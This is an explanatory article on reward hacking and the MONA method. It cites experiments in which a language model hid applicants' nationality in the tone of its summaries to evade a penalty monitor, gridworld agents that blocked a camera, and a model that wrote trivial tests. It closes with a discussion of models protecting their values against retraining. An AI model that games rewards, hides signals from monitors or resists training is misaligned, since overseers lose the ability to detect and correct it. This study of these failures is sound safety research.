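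The filter can also let a hack through if the reward model has already learned to reward it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the track. A reward model that had learned to reward collecting boosts would rate this behavior highly. In another of the seven tasks, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL resisted this hack only because the researchers supplied a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

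A common alternative is to penalise the agent for moving away from a trusted policy, as the KL penalty does for language models. Suppose the trusted policy earns an observed return of 4, the best honest policy earns 9 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a distance of 3. No single penalty per unit of distance makes the honest policy score highest, because the penalty would have to be below 2.5 for the honest policy to beat the trusted one and above 11 for it to beat the hacking one.

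Opryshko and colleagues made this calculation for policies from their four gridworlds, using two kinds of policy and two measures of distance. None of the ten runs had a suitable weight in nine of the 16 combinations, and all ten had one in two combinations.

### Making approval part of the objective

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind, changes the objective so that the agent gains nothing by setting up a later hack. In its basic form, the agent chooses the action with the highest

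r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

MONA uses the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be in place of the discounted next-state value that Q-learning would add. The overseer makes this prediction without seeing what follows the action.

Going down to the basement is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to an ordinary robot that knows about the scanner. To a MONA robot, it is worth only the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no reason to take a parcel to the basement would give none, even without knowing about the scanner. But MONA only addresses hacks that take several steps, so if the robot were already standing next to the scanner, the immediate reward of 20 would still give it an incentive to hack.

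Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, review invented loan applications. It summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only that summary. A second model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A rewarded decision earned 1 and any other lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

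The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For two applicants with identical finances, it described the Welsh one as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and the English one as having very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model received the same rewards and penalties but reached only about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

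### Guiding exploration or removing the incentive

MONA could work by keeping the agent from trying the hack or by giving the agent no reason to repeat the hack after trying it. Farquhar and colleagues separated these explanations in Camera Dropbox, a 4 by 4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward.

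The researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. MONA can therefore work even if the agent finds the flaw. In a separate programming task, the ordinary and MONA models both tried hacking strategies during training, but only the ordinary model learned to use them.

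In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. However, this kind of ordinary agent learned the hack in only two of its three training runs in the original paper.

These agents received perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced this with predictions from models trained on examples of intended and hacking behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. This result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that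 fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack.

### What MONA gives up

MONA can make an overseer's mistake harder to correct than Q-learning would. Suppose the approval for crossing the courtyard is the discounted reward the overseer would expect to earn from there. An overseer who knows the workshop would ring the bell, so the approval for crossing is 9. If the overseer has never visited the workshop and would dump the parcel on the bench, the approval is 0, and the robot uses the desk instead for a reward of 4.

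If the second robot crosses by chance, it still learns to ring the bell, because the reward of 10 is immediate. But MONA never passes that reward back to the decision in the lobby. A Q-learning robot learned to prefer the courtyard after three crossings, but this one wouldn't, however many crossings it made. Only the overseer can correct the mistake, by noticing what happened and approving of crossing in future.

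Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects what the overseer could achieve after each action, MONA earns at least as much as the overseer would. The robot fits this result because it rings the bell where the overseer would not. But MONA improves on the overseer only one step at a time, so it misses plans whose first steps look pointless.

Farquhar and colleagues give "Move 37" as an example of what MONA would probably miss. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. The researchers therefore recommend MONA for cases where people can't trust the measured outcome, and in 2025 they thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

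In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan questioned the example of Move 37 because commentators began to understand it soon after seeing it, so a strong human overseer might have approved it. He thought some opening moves discovered by Go programs were better examples, because people see their point only after following the game for ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expected the program could go well beyond human level, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves.

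A lower measured reward also does not always mean worse performance. In the programming task, the model wrote its own tests and then had to write code that passed them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which earned it more reward. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests that neither model saw.

### When the overseer approves of the first step

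MONA works only if the overseer doesn't reward the first step of a hack. If the overseer in the programming task had checked only whether the tests were correct, it would have approved easy and thorough tests equally. Filan pointed out that the result would then depend on which tests the model happened to try first. Lindner replied that the language model acting as overseer probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, despite being told to judge only correctness, and that people would behave similarly.

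Reward hacking can return when approval is based on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then gave the summary the reward that decision earned. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this led the copy to make the rewarded decision. They also warn against using a prediction market for approval, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it succeeded.

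In a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, Richard Ngo argued that a person's imagination can fail in a similar way. In Ngo's example, as Filan described it, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. The system then earns approval for the first step of a long plan, even though its training rewards only one step at a time.

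Lindner agreed that such a policy could earn the highest approval but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the argument starts with a system that already plans to mislead its overseer. Filan replied that such a policy could develop gradually. A system that designs chemicals might accidentally make one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and more generous with approval. If the overseer foresees giving that approval and takes it as a good sign, the system will learn to make the effect stronger.

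Lindner accepted that MONA would fail in this story but doubted that such cases were common. For MONA to fail this way, the overseer has to foresee the high reward without recognising the bad way it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither, or both, wouldn't encourage the plan.

### How the overseer stops seeing the evidence

When the overseer's judgement is the only source of reward, new judgements are the main way to correct old mistakes. But a model trained on a mistaken score produces fewer of the answers that would reveal the mistake.

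Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B by softmax at a temperature of 1, and B's score is too low. The model chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is A's score minus B's. An overseer who compares two random samples can distinguish A from B only if the pair contains both answers.

| Score gap | How often the model writes B | Pairs with both answers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
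| 0 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 90 |
| 6 | 1 in 404 | 5 |

Suppose B is better, and the overseer would choose it over A 73% of the time. At a gap of 3, a thousand pairs would produce about 66 votes for B and 24 for A, which is clear evidence that B is better. At a gap of 6, they would produce only about five useful votes, with about a 12% chance that most of them wrongly favour A.

Small errors in a reward model can produce gaps this large. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the reference policy favours neither answer, mistakenly scoring A 0.3 higher than the other answer produces a gap of 3, and scoring it 0.6 higher produces a gap of 6.

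The loop can also favour B. A few votes for B would raise its score, so the model would write it more often and the overseer would have more chances to choose it. This requires the developer to keep collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model, and the overseer to recognise that B is better. If the overseer sincerely prefers A, more comparisons only strengthen the mistake.

Even when B appears, the comparison may teach the program little, as in Li and Yan's example, where comparisons with a poor answer couldn't rank two good ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain why with an approximation:

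error in reward ≈ error in preference probability / [σ(g)(1 − σ(g))]

Here g is the true difference in reward between the two answers and σ(g) is the probability that the overseer chooses the better one. An error of 0.001 in that probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 when the answers are equally good, 0.02 when their rewards differ by 3, and 0.4 when they differ by 6.

The known guarantees for earlier methods therefore required exponentially more comparisons as the range of rewards grew. Chen and colleagues avoid this, much as Li and Yan do, by comparing each new answer with one from a recent version of the model. They replace that version at intervals and add a bonus for answers that seem likely to beat its answers. They prove that the number of comparisons then grows only polynomially, and they report better results than earlier methods on standard tests.

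Their analysis concerns how much can be learned from each comparison, so it doesn't measure how often a mistaken score eliminates a good answer. Bonuses for answers with uncertain scores could help bring such answers back, but only if the program's uncertainty estimate flags the mistaken low score as uncertain.

### Can learned values protect themselves?

A greedy agent uses its current estimates to choose what it experiences next, so low initial values can trap it. An agent that could predict the effects of its own training would arguably judge those effects by the values it already has. For example, a robot that valued desk deliveries and could foresee that visiting the workshop would change its preferences would have a reason to stay away. This could protect good values from a faulty reward, but it would protect the overseer's mistakes just as well.

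Opryshko and colleagues trace this idea, which they call current utility optimization, to theoretical work from the early 2010s and present MCVL as a practical version. Their experiments also suggest that ordinary agents don't protect their values this way. The agents without the filter started with the same values as those with it, but learned to prefer the hack once they found it.

In these experiments, the agent's early values lasted because the researchers built a filter to protect them, and even the filter failed when it looked only one update ahead. A single update rarely changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changed, its Q-values and reward model already rated the hack highly, so the filter didn't detect a problem. MCVL needed to forecast 500 updates ahead in the box task and up to 7,500 in the other gridworlds.

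A more capable model might do this without such a program. Lindner mentioned that a model that can already plan long-term could reason about its training and try to keep its behaviour from being trained away. It might, for example, avoid trying the behaviour its trainers want, leaving them little to reinforce.
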